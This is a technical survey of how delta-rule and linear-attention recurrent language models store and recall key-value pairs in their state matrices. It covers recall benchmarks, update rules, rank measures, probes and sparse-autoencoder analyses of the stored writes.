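The same study tested a DeltaNet language model trained on 15 billion tokens of web text. The model had 340 million parameters and 20 layers, each with 131,072 state entries. It received a passage followed by an exact repetition, again with the correct previous tokens supplied. For passages of 2,048 tokens, it predicted 56% of the repeated tokens correctly, compared with 95.4% for a similar softmax model. For passages of 4,096 tokens, its accuracy was about 50%, hardly better than its accuracy without the first copy, although the passage and its repetition together exceeded the training window at that length.

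Further training on copying raised DeltaNet's accuracy at 4,096 tokens to 99.8% without changing the size of its state. More training on longer passages brought accuracy to 98% at 16,384 tokens. The original model therefore failed because it hadn't learned to copy. However, learning to copy reduced its accuracy on ordinary text without an earlier copy from 49.4% to 22.4%.

Models get little practice at this kind of recall from ordinary text. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that only 1.7% of tokens completed a rare two-token sequence already seen in the same context. When the earlier occurrence was at least 512 tokens back, DeltaNet's loss on these tokens was 0.46 nats higher than softmax attention's, so it typically gave the right token about 37% less probability. On ordinary tokens the difference was only 0.04 nats.

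Two methods gave the model more practice during the last fifth of training. One inserts copies of earlier sentences later in the same context. The other gives up to five times the normal weight to tokens that the model predicts much better from the full context than from a window of at most 512 tokens. This second method can't give a token extra weight until the model has begun to use the distant clue that helps predict it. The table shows the effect of combining the two methods. The two recall tests, SWDE and FDA, measure how well the model retrieves specific facts from documents.

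| Model and training | SWDE | FDA | Wikipedia perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet, ordinary | 21.9% | 7.9% | 27.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet, both changes | 36.4% | 32.8% | 29.9 |
| Softmax attention, ordinary | 53.7% | 50.5% | 26.2 |
| Softmax attention, both changes | 60.6% | 70.2% | 27.9 |

Gated DeltaNet's score on FDA quadruples with the same state size, though its general prediction gets somewhat worse. Softmax attention also improves and still scores much higher, so a lack of relevant training explains only part of the gap between them.

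### Convolution, erasure and decay in very small models

Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, switched parts of a recurrent layer on and off one at a time to find out which ones matter for recall. Their one-layer models had 1,024 state entries and about 29,000 parameters, and they call their results preliminary. The hardest version of their main test had 32 pairs, with values drawn from only 26 tokens. By the estimate above, a state of this size can hold well over 32 such pairs, so low scores on this test probably reflect what the models learned rather than how much they could store.

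The erasure comparisons in the table use RWKV-7, a recurrent layer with per-channel decay and an erasing term similar to DeltaNet's. The other rows use the DeltaNet family.

| Component | Recall without it | Recall with it |
|---|---|---|
| Short convolution | 51.8% | 98.3% |
| Short convolution, best learning rate for each model | 87.0% | 99.9% |
| Erasure, in a layer without convolution | 38.2% | 70.2% |
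| Erasure, in a layer with convolution | 95.8% | 99.2% |
| Decay gate, in a layer without convolution | 56.1% | 51.8% |

Most of DeltaNet's apparent 46-point gain from the convolution disappears once each model is trained at its best learning rate. Mamba-2, by contrast, never exceeded 17.2% without its convolution at any learning rate that Boesch and Wee tried. DeltaNet may depend less on the convolution because it has a second way to combine neighbouring tokens. When it processes a value token, its transition matrix changes the direction of the key under which the previous token was stored, while Mamba-2's single decay gate only shrinks that key. This would also explain why erasure adds so little when a convolution is present.

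The difference for the decay gate is within the variation between training runs. It looked like a loss of about 32 points after three runs, but the effect disappeared after 17 more. Results from only a few runs of such small models are therefore weak evidence.

Another of their tests distinguishes interference from lack of space. The model sees four pairs, then a stretch of distracting tokens in the same format, then one query. Every recurrent model scored at chance, about 2%, including a Gated DeltaNet with convolution that could store 32 pairs almost perfectly in the other test. Accuracy was just as low with 64 tokens as with 256, so gradual fading can't explain the failure either. Boesch and Wee argue that a single answer at the end of each sequence gives the network almost no signal about which tokens to store, so distractors overwrite the pairs.

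Experiments that varied the distance between the pairs and the query during training support this. With the architecture unchanged, accuracy in the best runs rose from chance to 100%. Seven of ten runs succeeded, compared with one of ten when training supervised more answers but kept the distance fixed. At 512 tokens, all six runs succeeded when the schedule lengthened the distance only while accuracy stayed high, and all six failed when it lengthened the distance at a set pace. Boesch and Wee report a similar effect in converted language models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, but these models fell to chance on tokens outside the set used in recall training.

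### How much of the key space trained models use

The rank of S counts the independent directions in it and can't exceed the number of tokens read, d_k or d_v. Plain rank counts a direction even if almost nothing is stored there, so researchers use an effective rank based on the singular values σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ …, which measure how strongly the matrix responds along each of its main directions. Nazari and Rusch define it as

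effective rank = (σ_1² + σ_2² + …) / σ_1²

and divide by the smaller of d_k and d_v to get the share of the available space in use.

If one of 128 singular values is 10 and the rest are 1, the effective rank is 2.3, or 1.8% of the maximum. All 128 directions are still distinguishable, but a readout along a weak one is sensitive to errors in the query. A small error along the strong direction has ten times as much effect, relative to the readout, as it would if all singular values were equal. Nazari and Rusch prove that this worst-case factor is at least one over the square root of the effective rank as a fraction of its maximum, which gives 7.5 in this example. In a trained DeltaNet with 370 million parameters, they found a skewed spectrum with a long tail of small singular values.

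Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs*, instead measure rank by counting the singular values larger than a ten-thousandth of the largest. The matrix in the example would score 128 on this measure, so results from the two measures can't be compared directly. In Qwen3-Next, about half the Gated DeltaNet heads stay at a very low rank and half rise to nearly 128. Each head stays in the same group whether the input is prose, code or mathematics, which suggests that the trained weights largely determine a head's rank.

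Removing the high-rank heads did less damage than removing the low-rank ones, even though high-rank heads would seem to hold the most information. In the Instruct version of the model, accuracy at finding a piece of information planted in a long text fell from 93.8% to 90.6% without the high-rank heads and to 46.9% without the low-rank ones. In the Thinking version, it fell from 90.6% to 62.5% and 43.8%, respectively. Sun and colleagues suggest that high-rank heads store everything and fill up with noise, while low-rank heads store information selectively.

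These scores only weakly support that explanation. All of them are multiples of 1/32, so each test probably had 32 questions, and the drop from 93.8% to 90.6% would be a single question. The drop to 62.5% also shows that high-rank heads aren't generally redundant. A head can have low rank just because its memory fades fast. With a half-life of one token, anything written more than about 13 tokens ago is below the cutoff. Removing heads that handle the last few words could ruin a needle test even if none of them stored the needle.

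Nazari and Rusch removed half the key channels, rather than whole heads, from a Gated DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters and then briefly trained it further. When they chose the channels with their rank-based method, Wikipedia perplexity was 16.3, slightly better than the original model's 16.8, presumably because of the extra training. On LAMBADA, another text benchmark, perplexity rose from 9.7 to 12.0. Choosing the channels at random worked almost as well, with perplexities of 16.9 on Wikipedia and 11.5 on LAMBADA.

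Next-word prediction can therefore do without about half of the key space, but removing it harms recall. In the rank-based version of this reduction, needle accuracy at 4,000 tokens fell from 81.3% to 61.9%. Directions with little energy may still hold facts that few predictions need, so low effective rank is poor evidence that the rest of the matrix is empty. In the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B, whose attention layers can find the needle, accuracy stayed at 100% after the same reduction.

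### Pairs that the update rule loses

Some crosstalk comes from the update rule and not from the size of the matrix, because each delta-rule step takes only the current pair into account. The best matrix for all pairs so far is the one with the smallest total squared error:

S* = C_t G_t⁻¹

C_t = Σ v_i k_iᵀ and G_t = Σ k_i k_iᵀ + λI

where λ is a small constant that ensures the inverse exists. C_t is the state of linear attention, and G_t records how the keys overlap. Linear attention in effect treats G_t as the identity matrix.

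Tumma and colleagues prove that a modified delta rule produces S* at every step. It reads the old value with k_t as usual, but writes the residual under a different key:

k̃_t = G_{t−1}⁻¹ k_t / (1 + k_tᵀ G_{t−1}⁻¹ k_t)

S_t = S_{t−1} + (v_t − S_{t−1} k_t) k̃_tᵀ

In the example with two tilted keys, the state after the first write returns (3, 1) for k_1 = (1, 0), and the residual for k_2 = (0.6, 0.8) is (−1.8, 1.4), as before. With a very small λ, the new write key is (0, 1.25). It is orthogonal to k_1 and has a dot product of 1 with k_2, so the write corrects the readout at k_2 without changing the readout at k_1. The resulting state has rows (3, −2.25) and (1, 1.75), which is the matrix from the introduction that returns both values exactly.

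*DeltaNet-PC* uses this rule, known as recursive least squares, and compares it with simpler ones. The task is to store a sequence of 256 symbols in a 256 by 256 matrix and then recall it in order, using each recalled symbol to look up the next. Recall was 100% with least squares, 66% with plain addition and 26% with the delta rule; chance is 10%. Beyond 256 symbols, least squares also began to make errors.

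The delta rule's low score doesn't mean it generally stores less than addition. *DeltaNet-PC* tested it at full write strength on every step, which erases a large part of the older pairs, whereas Lindqvist and Orvieto's DeltaNet learned its write strengths and retrieved more pairs than linear attention. With random keys, plain addition would have recalled nearly all 256 symbols from such a small set. The keys in *DeltaNet-PC* combine one of a few symbols with a position, and they probably overlap much more than random keys would. Its networks also learned by predictive coding, a method with only local updates, and none was a language model.

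Least squares also has a weakness, which is that it handles corrections poorly. In the earlier example where the text corrects Anna's number, it weights both pairs equally and returns the average of the two values instead of the newer one. It would need some way to give old pairs less weight.

Using the full inverse of G_t requires the layer to carry a second d_k by d_k matrix, and each inverse depends on the one before, which prevents a GPU from processing many tokens at once. To avoid this, Tumma and colleagues keep only the diagonal of G_t, a running sum of squared key entries with its own decay. Their Preconditioned DeltaNet writes less strongly in channels that earlier keys have used heavily, but it limits the adjustment and can't represent overlaps that involve combinations of channels.

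The gains are small but fairly consistent. In models with 340 million parameters, average accuracy on five retrieval tasks rose from 22.6% to 23.8% for DeltaNet and from 24.8% to 26.2% for Gated DeltaNet. Training slowed by about 10% for the gated version. At 1 billion parameters, Gated DeltaNet improved from 33.9% to 35.0%. The diagonal version recovers only part of the gain that exact least squares could offer, so it is still unclear how much language models could benefit from better update rules.

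### Exact copies of the largest writes

Another approach is to accept that the matrix will lose some pairs and store a few separately. *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (Cui, 2026) describes HOLA, which adds a small cache of exact keys and values to every Gated DeltaNet layer. Each cache keeps the 64 tokens with the largest β‖r‖, the write strength times the length of the residual. These are the tokens that changed the matrix most when they were written, regardless of their age.

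HOLA reads the cache with a softmax, but when keys and queries have length one, the softmax spreads its weight far too evenly. Even a perfect match among 64 entries would get only about 3.5% of the weight. HOLA therefore uses longer versions of the keys and queries for the cache and keeps the short ones for S, where long keys would make the delta rule unstable. In a model with 46 million parameters, perplexity was 70.2 without a cache, 70.1 with the flat softmax, and 59.5 with the sharper one.

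Cui also trained a version that caches the 64 most recent tokens instead. The table compares models with 340 million parameters, trained on sequences of 2,000 tokens.

| Model | Wikipedia perplexity | Needle recall at 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 27.3 | 14% |
| With a cache of recent tokens | 25.0 | 24% |
| HOLA | 22.9 | 58% |

About half of the improvement in perplexity comes from having any exact cache, and the rest from choosing tokens by the size of their write. For the distant needle, the choice of tokens matters much more. But the size of a write only indirectly predicts what the matrix will forget, because it doesn't account for later decay or overwriting.

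HOLA has only 64 lasting entries per layer, so it can't keep every fact in a text that contains many. On FDA it reached 20.1%, compared with 11.7% for Gated DeltaNet and 46.1% for a published softmax model with similar training. Cui trained each of the 340-million-parameter models only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

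## Reading stored pairs out of the matrix

A state matrix can hold thousands of key-value pairs, but it doesn't store them as a list. Someone who has the key for Anna's phone number can multiply the matrix by that key and read the result. The matrix alone is not enough to determine which pairs were stored, because many different sets of pairs can produce exactly the same matrix.

### Looking up a known key

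A delta-rule layer does this kind of lookup at every token, because it reads the old value for the current key before it writes. *A Persistent-State Dataflow Accelerator for Memory-Bound Linear Attention Decode on FPGA* (2026), which describes a chip design for Gated DeltaNet, labels this step "retrieval". A researcher can do the same lookup with any key. Suppose a prompt lists A 4, B 7, C 2, and the researcher wants to know whether one head's state S returns 7 for B at the end of the prompt.

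1. Run a similar list through the model, with B in the same place, and save the key k that the head computes where it would write B's value.
2. Multiply the state from the original prompt by this key to get S k.
3. Apply the rest of the layer, y = W_o (g ⊙ c ⊙ S k / rms(S k)). Here rms is the root mean square of the entries, c holds the trained channel scales, g is the output gate, and W_o is this head's part of the output matrix.
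4. Multiply y by the matrix that turns the model's last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and see whether "7" scores highest.

If the possible answers are known, one can stop after the multiplication and compare S k with the value vectors that the head computes for 4, 7 and 2 in similar lists. This avoids the gate, which depends on the token where the model reads, not on the pair. It also avoids the vocabulary scores, which skip all later layers and can miss a value that those layers would have turned into the right token. Implementations multiply the readout by a constant, which Liu and Gu give as the square root of the dimension, but the normalisation cancels it.

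Getting the right key is the hardest part. Because of the short convolution, the key for B may contain some of the "7" that follows it, which is the number the researcher is trying to recover. Averaging the keys from several lists with different numbers after B would reduce this problem. The layer also may not write the pair when it reaches the value. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, traced key information through the convolutions of small Mamba models trained on recall. The convolution carried this information to neighbouring tokens, but it reached the value token in only one of the trained models.

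### Crosstalk, changed keys and different queries

The readout contains crosstalk from other pairs even when the researcher uses the exact stored key. If the key differs from the stored one, the readout also contains a weaker copy of the right value. The table gives the combined error for an additive 128 by 128 memory that holds 101 pairs, with random keys and random values of equal length.

| Cosine between the researcher's key and the stored key | Cosine between the readout and the right value |
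|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 0.32 |

A wrong value typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with the readout. By the estimate used earlier for capacity, the highest cosine among 31 wrong values is roughly 0.23, and among 4,095 it is roughly 0.36. A key with a cosine of 0.3 to the stored one should therefore usually pick out the right value among 32 candidates, but usually not among 4,096. This makes a reported lookup success hard to interpret without the number of candidates.

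The lookup also returns a vector for keys that were never stored, and after normalisation this vector is as large as the readout for a stored key. A researcher therefore needs a baseline, such as the readouts for letters that don't occur in the prompt, and should record the length of S k before normalising it.

The model reads with queries, which have their own trained matrices and convolution filters. Training doesn't push a query to equal the key if another direction retrieves the value better. In the earlier example with keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the delta rule left a state that returns (1.92, 1.84) for the first key instead of its value, (3, 1). The query (0.8, −0.6) returns (2.4, 0.8) from the same state, which is exactly 0.8 times the right value, and normalisation removes the factor of 0.8. This query works because it is orthogonal to the second key and so avoids all crosstalk from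 it.

A lookup with the key can thus make a pair look damaged when the model could still retrieve it perfectly. *Q-Delta* (2026) notes more generally that reading with the query gives information about stored values that reading with the key doesn't. If the prompt contains a question, the best vector to read with is the query the model computes at the question. S q is then what the head retrieves, while S k is what it would erase if it wrote to that key again.

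### Different pairs, same matrix

Without a key, one would like to break S into the outer products that produced it. Let e_1 = (1, 0) and e_2 = (0, 1), and suppose a memory stores v_1 under e_1 and v_2 under e_2. A second memory stores

(v_1 + v_2)/√2 under (e_1 + e_2)/√2

(v_1 − v_2)/√2 under (e_1 − e_2)/√2.

Its state is

½ (v_1 + v_2)(e_1 + e_2)ᵀ + ½ (v_1 − v_2)(e_1 − e_2)ᵀ = v_1 e_1ᵀ + v_2 e_2ᵀ,

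because the mixed terms cancel. The two memories are identical in every entry and return the same output for every query. With v_1 = (3, 1) and v_2 = (0, 2), both have rows (3, 0) and (1, 2), although the second one stored (2.12, 2.12) and (2.12, −0.71). The keys in each memory are orthogonal and have length one, so the delta rule with β = 1 gives this result just as plain addition does.

There is nothing special about the factor √2. If the columns of K are orthonormal keys and the columns of V are their values, then for any rotation matrix R

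(V R)(K R)ᵀ = V R Rᵀ Kᵀ = V Kᵀ,

so there are infinitely many lists with equally valid keys. The matrix doesn't reveal the number of pairs either. A text that gives Anna's number as 4 and corrects it to 7 can leave the same state as a text that gives only 7. Simple counting leads to the same conclusion. A pair with 128-dimensional vectors consists of 256 numbers, so 64 pairs already contain as many numbers as the whole 128 by 128 matrix.

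The matrix still holds some information about the writes. Nazari and Rusch prove that the rows of S are always linear combinations of the keys so far, and its columns are linear combinations of the values. So if a column has a component in some direction, at least one token's value had a component in that direction. Once there have been 128 linearly independent keys and values, however, this constraint no longer rules out any direction.

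A researcher who knows the text and the model's weights can avoid the problem by running the model again to get every key, value and gate, then computing the surviving writes exactly. Even an unknown text might be recoverable by guessing. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) shows that different prompts almost surely give different internal vectors in a transformer. Its algorithm recovers the prompt from left to right, trying every possible next token after the part already recovered and checking which one reproduces the saved vector.

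A similar search might work for a recurrent layer if someone had saved the state after every token, but the paper's result doesn't cover state matrices. With only the final state, the search would have to try whole texts, and there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token texts with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

### Why singular vectors aren't the stored pairs

Singular value decomposition seems to offer a way around the ambiguity. It writes any matrix as

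S = σ_1 a_1 b_1ᵀ + σ_2 a_2 b_2ᵀ + …

where the vectors b_i are orthonormal, and so are the vectors a_i. This looks like a list of values σ_i a_i under keys b_i, and it is unique apart from signs if all the singular values differ. But the decomposition gets this uniqueness by requiring both the keys and the values to be orthogonal, and a network has no reason to store pairs that meet this requirement.

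For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (1, 2), it gives the following.

| | First key | First value | Second key | Second value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored pairs | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Singular vectors | (0.96, 0.29) | (2.87, 1.54) | (−0.29, 0.96) | (−0.87, 1.62) |

The stored keys are orthogonal but the values aren't, which is enough to change both entries in the list. The singular value decomposition would recover the pairs if the values were also orthogonal and had different lengths. If the values were orthogonal but equally long, the singular values would be equal, and every rotated version of the list would again be a valid decomposition.

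The first singular vectors show what the matrix responds to most strongly. In a trained model, this could equally be a single pair or a direction shared by hundreds of keys, such as the average key. Direct inspection of states has so far produced summary statistics. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) plots the state matrices of three generations of 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV models and measures the size of their entries and their effective rank. The newest generation, the only one with an erasing term like DeltaNet's, had smaller entries and, after more than 32 tokens, a lower rank. The paper suggests that this generation compresses information better, but these measurements don't identify anything that the matrices store.

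### Rotating keys and queries together

The stored pairs are ambiguous even when we know how the layer used its matrix, because rotating all keys and queries together leaves every readout unchanged, as noted earlier. If a rotation matrix T turns every key k into T k and every query q into T q, the state changes from S to S Tᵀ at every step. To see this, put S_{t−1}Tᵀ and T k_t into the update:

α_t S_{t−1}Tᵀ (I − β_t T k_t k_tᵀ Tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ Tᵀ = [α_t S_{t−1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ] Tᵀ = S_t Tᵀ

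The products TᵀT in the middle cancel because T is a rotation. They cancel again when the layer reads, since S_t Tᵀ T q_t = S_t q_t.

A single entry of S is therefore uninformative on its own. A suitable rotation turns the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (1, 2) into one with rows (1.34, −2.68) and (2.24, 0). The largest entry has changed and the zero has moved, but the new matrix gives the same readouts when the queries are rotated too. Only quantities that the rotation preserves can describe the memory itself. These include the singular values, the length of each row, and the readout for a particular token's query.

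Plain linear attention gives the same output when any invertible matrix transforms the keys and its inverse transpose transforms the queries. Nazari and Rusch point out that a DeltaNet layer allows only rotations and reflections, because other transformations would change I − βkkᵀ into a matrix that no longer has the delta-rule form.

Because a trained layer applies a channel-wise convolution and SiLU, a researcher can build a reordering of the channels into its weights, but not such a rotation. The researcher can still rotate the keys, queries and states saved from a run, because these come after the convolution.

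Training can therefore give individual channels distinct roles even though the recurrence treats all directions alike. The keys that Tumma and colleagues examined lay unusually close to the channel axes. It may be reasonable to ask what a column of S does in one model, but column 17 in one head has no relation to column 17 in another head, or in the same model retrained from a different starting point.

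The algebra is different when each channel has its own decay gate, as in Kimi Delta Attention and Gated DeltaNet-2. A rotation would mix fast-fading channels with slow-fading ones, and no set of per-channel gates could then reproduce the original behaviour. We should therefore be able to learn more from a single column in these layers, at least about how long its contents last.

### What a probe on the state could find

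Instead of working out the right key, a researcher can train a probe, a small model that predicts some property from a network's internal numbers. A linear probe multiplies every entry of S by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights form a matrix W = a bᵀ, this sum equals

aᵀ S b,

which is the dot product of the vector a with the readout for the key b. The lookup described above is thus a linear probe with only 256 free numbers, 128 for the key and 128 for the value. If someone trained an unrestricted probe to detect a particular pair and its weights came out close to this form, that would be good evidence that the head stores the pair as a key and a value.

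An unrestricted probe on a 128 by 128 head has 16,384 inputs. If it has fewer training examples than inputs, it can normally fit any labels, including random ones. It would need about 67 million weights to choose among 4,096 possible values. Even if it succeeds on new examples, it may have learned to compute the answer from other information in the state instead of reading out an answer stored there.

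Control tasks test for this. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by Hewitt and Liang, proposes training the same kind of probe on random labels and comparing the results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the resulting measure as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe with 90% accuracy on the real task and 80% on the control has a selectivity of 10 points, which makes it weaker evidence than a probe with 70% on the real task and 5% on the control. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. For stored pairs, a suitable control would train the probe on answers taken from other sequences.

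Few people have trained probes on the states of pretrained delta-rule models. *S0 Tuning* (2026) describes one for Qwen3.5, whose Gated DeltaNet layers each hold about 524,000 state entries. The probe was trained to predict whether the model would solve a problem from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. Its input was the state after the last prompt token, reduced to the 64 directions that varied most between problems.

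The probe's AUC was 0.93. AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen solved problem above an unsolved one, so 0.5 is chance. A probe on the vectors that pass between layers reached 0.90.

Both figures come from the best layer, and choosing the best layer tends to raise scores when there are so few problems. The paper reports no control task and presents the difference between the figures as descriptive. The result also has little bearing on stored pairs, because a problem's difficulty is a general property of the text that a summary could contain, and the reduction to 64 directions probably discards most of what distinguishes one pair from another. No published probe appears to recover individual pairs from the state of a pretrained delta-rule model.

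### Information that the model doesn't use

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) applied a probe to a language model's final-layer vectors on trials where the model had answered wrongly. In one setting, the probe recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses the information a probe has found by removing that information and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises the main lesson from such experiments, which is that a probe's accuracy needn't correspond to how much the model depends on the information. The removal has to be complete, or the model can use what is left, and it mustn't damage anything else. Both conditions are hard to meet in a state matrix because all the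 stored pairs share the same matrix entries.

Copying states between prompts can also test whether a model uses them, without decoding anything. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave Qwen3.5-9B two prompts with the same dictionary of eight pairs but different questions. Just before the last token, they copied the states of three neighbouring Gated DeltaNet layers from the first prompt into the second. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the first prompt's question. Copying the states of the first three recurrent layers, or of the three immediately before the effective ones, never had this effect.

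The effective states therefore contain the information about which entry the question is about, and the model uses it. Since both prompts had the same dictionary, the experiment can't show whether the states also held the dictionary's pairs. It also doesn't show what form the information takes, which a probe would help determine. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) swap caches between prompts. They likewise limit their conclusions to what the state causes and leave trained probes to future work.

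### Finding the pairs in small trained models

When a small model is trained only on recall, we know what its memory has to contain. In *Constant-Memory Recall*, Larson (2026) trained a DeltaNet variant with two blocks, each with one 64 by 64 state. Every sequence links 32 words in a new random cycle, so each word is a key and the next word in the cycle is its value. The pairs take up 224 tokens. A short query then gives one word, and the model has to output its successor.

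The model chose the right word 99.95% of the time on average over three training runs. Accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher when repeated filler extended the text to 1,798 tokens. Only the 32 words in the sequence counted as possible answers, so chance is 3.1%. The model might do worse if it had to choose from the full vocabulary.

To find out where the pairs were stored, Larson set one state to zero after the model read the pairs and before it read the query.

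| State set to zero | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.95% | 100% | 99.90% |
| First block | 3.39% | 0.12% | 0.02% |
| Second block | 99.95% | 99.49% | 99.90% |

The first state is necessary for recall, and the contents of the second state at that point hardly matter. Without the first state, two of the model's scores are far below chance, so its answers aren't random. It may be outputting some word that is always wrong, such as the one named in the query.

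Arora and colleagues located retrieval in the first layer by a different method. They trained small models on 32 pairs and replaced the queried key in the list with another token, which lowered a DeltaNet's average probability for the right answer from 84.8% to 1.3%. Then they restored the original vector at one position in the second layer's input. Restoring it at the query brought the probability back to 84.7%, while restoring it at the key or the value left the probability at about 1%. The answer had therefore already reached the query's position by the end of the first layer. In a transformer, restoring the vector at the value token worked instead, because attention first copies the key's identity to the value and looks it up in a later layer.

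The pairs were not easy to read even when the state holding them was known. Larson trained linear probes on 24,576 examples to map a readout to the vector for the right word. The table compares their average cosine with that of probes trained on shuffled answers.

| Input to the probe | Cosine | Cosine with shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|
| First state, read with the first block's query | 0.118 | 0.112 |
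| Second state, read with its actual query | 0.167 | 0.104 |
| Final vector before the word scores | 0.894 | 0.094 |

The probe on the first state did practically no better than its control, even though recall fails without that state. Larson notes that this doesn't show that every linear readout would fail or that the storage is nonlinear. One possible explanation is that the first block retrieves the value when it reaches the word named in the query, and the second block then carries it to the end of the query. A readout taken at the end would miss that retrieval. This would also explain why the second state shows a faint trace of the answer and why clearing that state before the query does no harm.

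The high cosine for the final vector is partly a product of training, because Larson's loss directly rewarded similarity to the vector of the right word. The loss did not reward a readable state. In pretrained models, a failed vocabulary lookup therefore does not prove that a state holds no pairs.

The way the experiment builds its keys limits how far it applies to ordinary layers. Each key combines 42% learned vector and 58% fixed random vector for that token, scaled to length one. If both parts start at length one, two keys for the same word have a cosine of about 0.66 even when their learned parts are unrelated. Keys in Qwen's layers have no such fixed part and can vary much more with context.

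The model also failed to learn 48 pairs, but it had only a quarter of the training. At the earlier ratio of one retrieved pair per 32 state entries, a 64 by 64 state should hold about 128 pairs, so insufficient training is a more likely cause than lack of space. A transformer trained on the same task stayed at chance accuracy for reasons Larson couldn't identify, so the experiment doesn't show how the model compares with attention.

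### A memory with explicit slots

Another approach is to design a layer in which each write affects only a small, identifiable part of the memory. *Sparse Delta Memory* (Cabannes, Mazaré and colleagues, 2026) replaces the dense state of Gated DeltaNet with a large table. Each row, or slot, holds one vector of the same length as a value vector. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, each head has 57,600 slots.

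For every token, the layer computes two lists of 240 scores and adds every score in the first to every score in the second. This gives one score per slot without a separate key entry for each. The layer picks the 64 slots with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights that sum to one. Then it applies the gated delta rule to these slots alone. It shrinks their contents by α, takes their weighted sum to get the old value, and writes β times the residual back to each slot in proportion to its weight. The other slots don't change. To read, the layer selects 64 slots in a similar way and returns their weighted sum.

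The table is designed for capacity rather than readability. At 8 billion parameters, it is several thousand times larger than the state of a comparable Gated DeltaNet but needs about the same number of arithmetic operations per token. With the table, the average score on RULER at lengths from 4,000 to 131,000 tokens was 50.3, compared with 34.3 for Gated DeltaNet and 61.3 for full attention.

The design should also make the contents easier to list, though Cabannes and colleagues don't test this. Saving the layer's choice of slots for each token would show which tokens wrote to a given slot. The design also limits the mixing of keys shown in the example with e_1 and e_2. If each key could use only one slot, the alternative key (e_1 + e_2)/√2 would be impossible, and only the original list would remain. Sparse dictionaries, which describe a state as a sum of a few learned components, rely on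 a similar restriction. The layer also has no convolution, so a token's key depends only on its own vector, although earlier layers have added context to that vector.

Each write is spread over up to 64 slots, so a single slot still doesn't correspond to a stored pair. In the trained models, the 32 most heavily weighted slots receive about 85% of each write. The table has 57,600 slots, so the average slot has received one update after 900 tokens and about nine after 8,192. Collisions affect recall, since making the keys as distinct as possible raised exact-match accuracy about tenfold in a controlled test with the same table size.

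Training sets the table's initial contents, which the model uses for general knowledge, so a slot's vector mixes what the model learned in training with what it has read in the prompt. Training with the initial table fixed at zero would remove that mixture, but it lowered the 1.4-billion-parameter model's RULER average from 31.4 to 28.0.

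## Replacing and editing individual writes

Singular vectors don't recover the stored pairs, because the values a network stores need not be orthogonal. Sparse autoencoders rely on a weaker assumption. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of patterns from many samples of another network's internal numbers. It is trained to rebuild each sample as a weighted sum of only a few patterns, in the hope that each pattern corresponds to something a person can name.

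Researchers usually train these dictionaries on the vectors that pass between layers, even in recurrent models. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026), for example, does this for a small Mamba model. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) instead trains them on state matrices, then tests whether a dictionary entry can replace one token's write.

### Dictionary entries shaped like writes

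Each entry, called an atom, is an outer product a bᵀ, where b acts as a key and a as a value. This form suits the replacement test because a token's write, β v kᵀ, is also an outer product. An atom not restricted to this form could mix many writes.

To train the dictionaries, Young ran 5,000 web passages of 1,024 tokens each through Qwen3.5-0.8B and saved the states of three Gated DeltaNet layers. Each head has its own dictionary of 2,048 atoms, which describes the difference between the current state and the head's average state M using about 32 atoms at a time:

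S_t − M ≈ c_1 a_1 b_1ᵀ + c_2 a_2 b_2ᵀ + …

The training data are whole states, not individual writes, so an atom may describe one common write or a direction that hundreds of writes have built up together.

In the head that Young studied most, head 4 of layer 9, only 316 atoms remained in use. Young measured each atom's cosine with the model's own writes at the positions where the atom was active. This divided them into 222 "registers", with a typical cosine of 0.26, and 94 "bundles", with cosines near zero.

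The cosine between two outer products is the cosine between their values times the cosine between their keys, so a result of 0.26 could come from two cosines of about 0.51. When optimally scaled, an atom with a cosine of 0.26 to a write accounts for 0.26², or about 7%, of the write's squared norm. Registers therefore match native writes far better than chance, but only loosely.

### The replacement test

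At a chosen token, the test takes the atom with the largest coefficient c and changes the state to

S_t − β_t v_t k_tᵀ + c a bᵀ.

The model then continues from this state. Young uses KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes, to measure how far the model's output probabilities move from the original ones. One control deletes the write without adding anything, and another adds a random atom with the same coefficient. The table gives median divergences for head 4 in each layer.

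| Layer | Positions | Atom | Deletion | Random atom | Atom beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 1,851 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1,500 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

In head 4, the atom came closer to the original output than deletion did at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions. The other layer 9 heads with active atoms scored between 82.6% and 93.2%, so head 4 isn't exceptional.

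Beating deletion is a fairly weak test, because a win by any margin counts. The atom's median divergence is 63% below deletion's at layer 9, but less than a third below it at layers 1 and 17. Even at layer 9, inserting a typical atom changed the model's most likely next token about 40% of the time. Deletion changed it about two thirds of the time, and an atom that reproduced the write would almost never change it.

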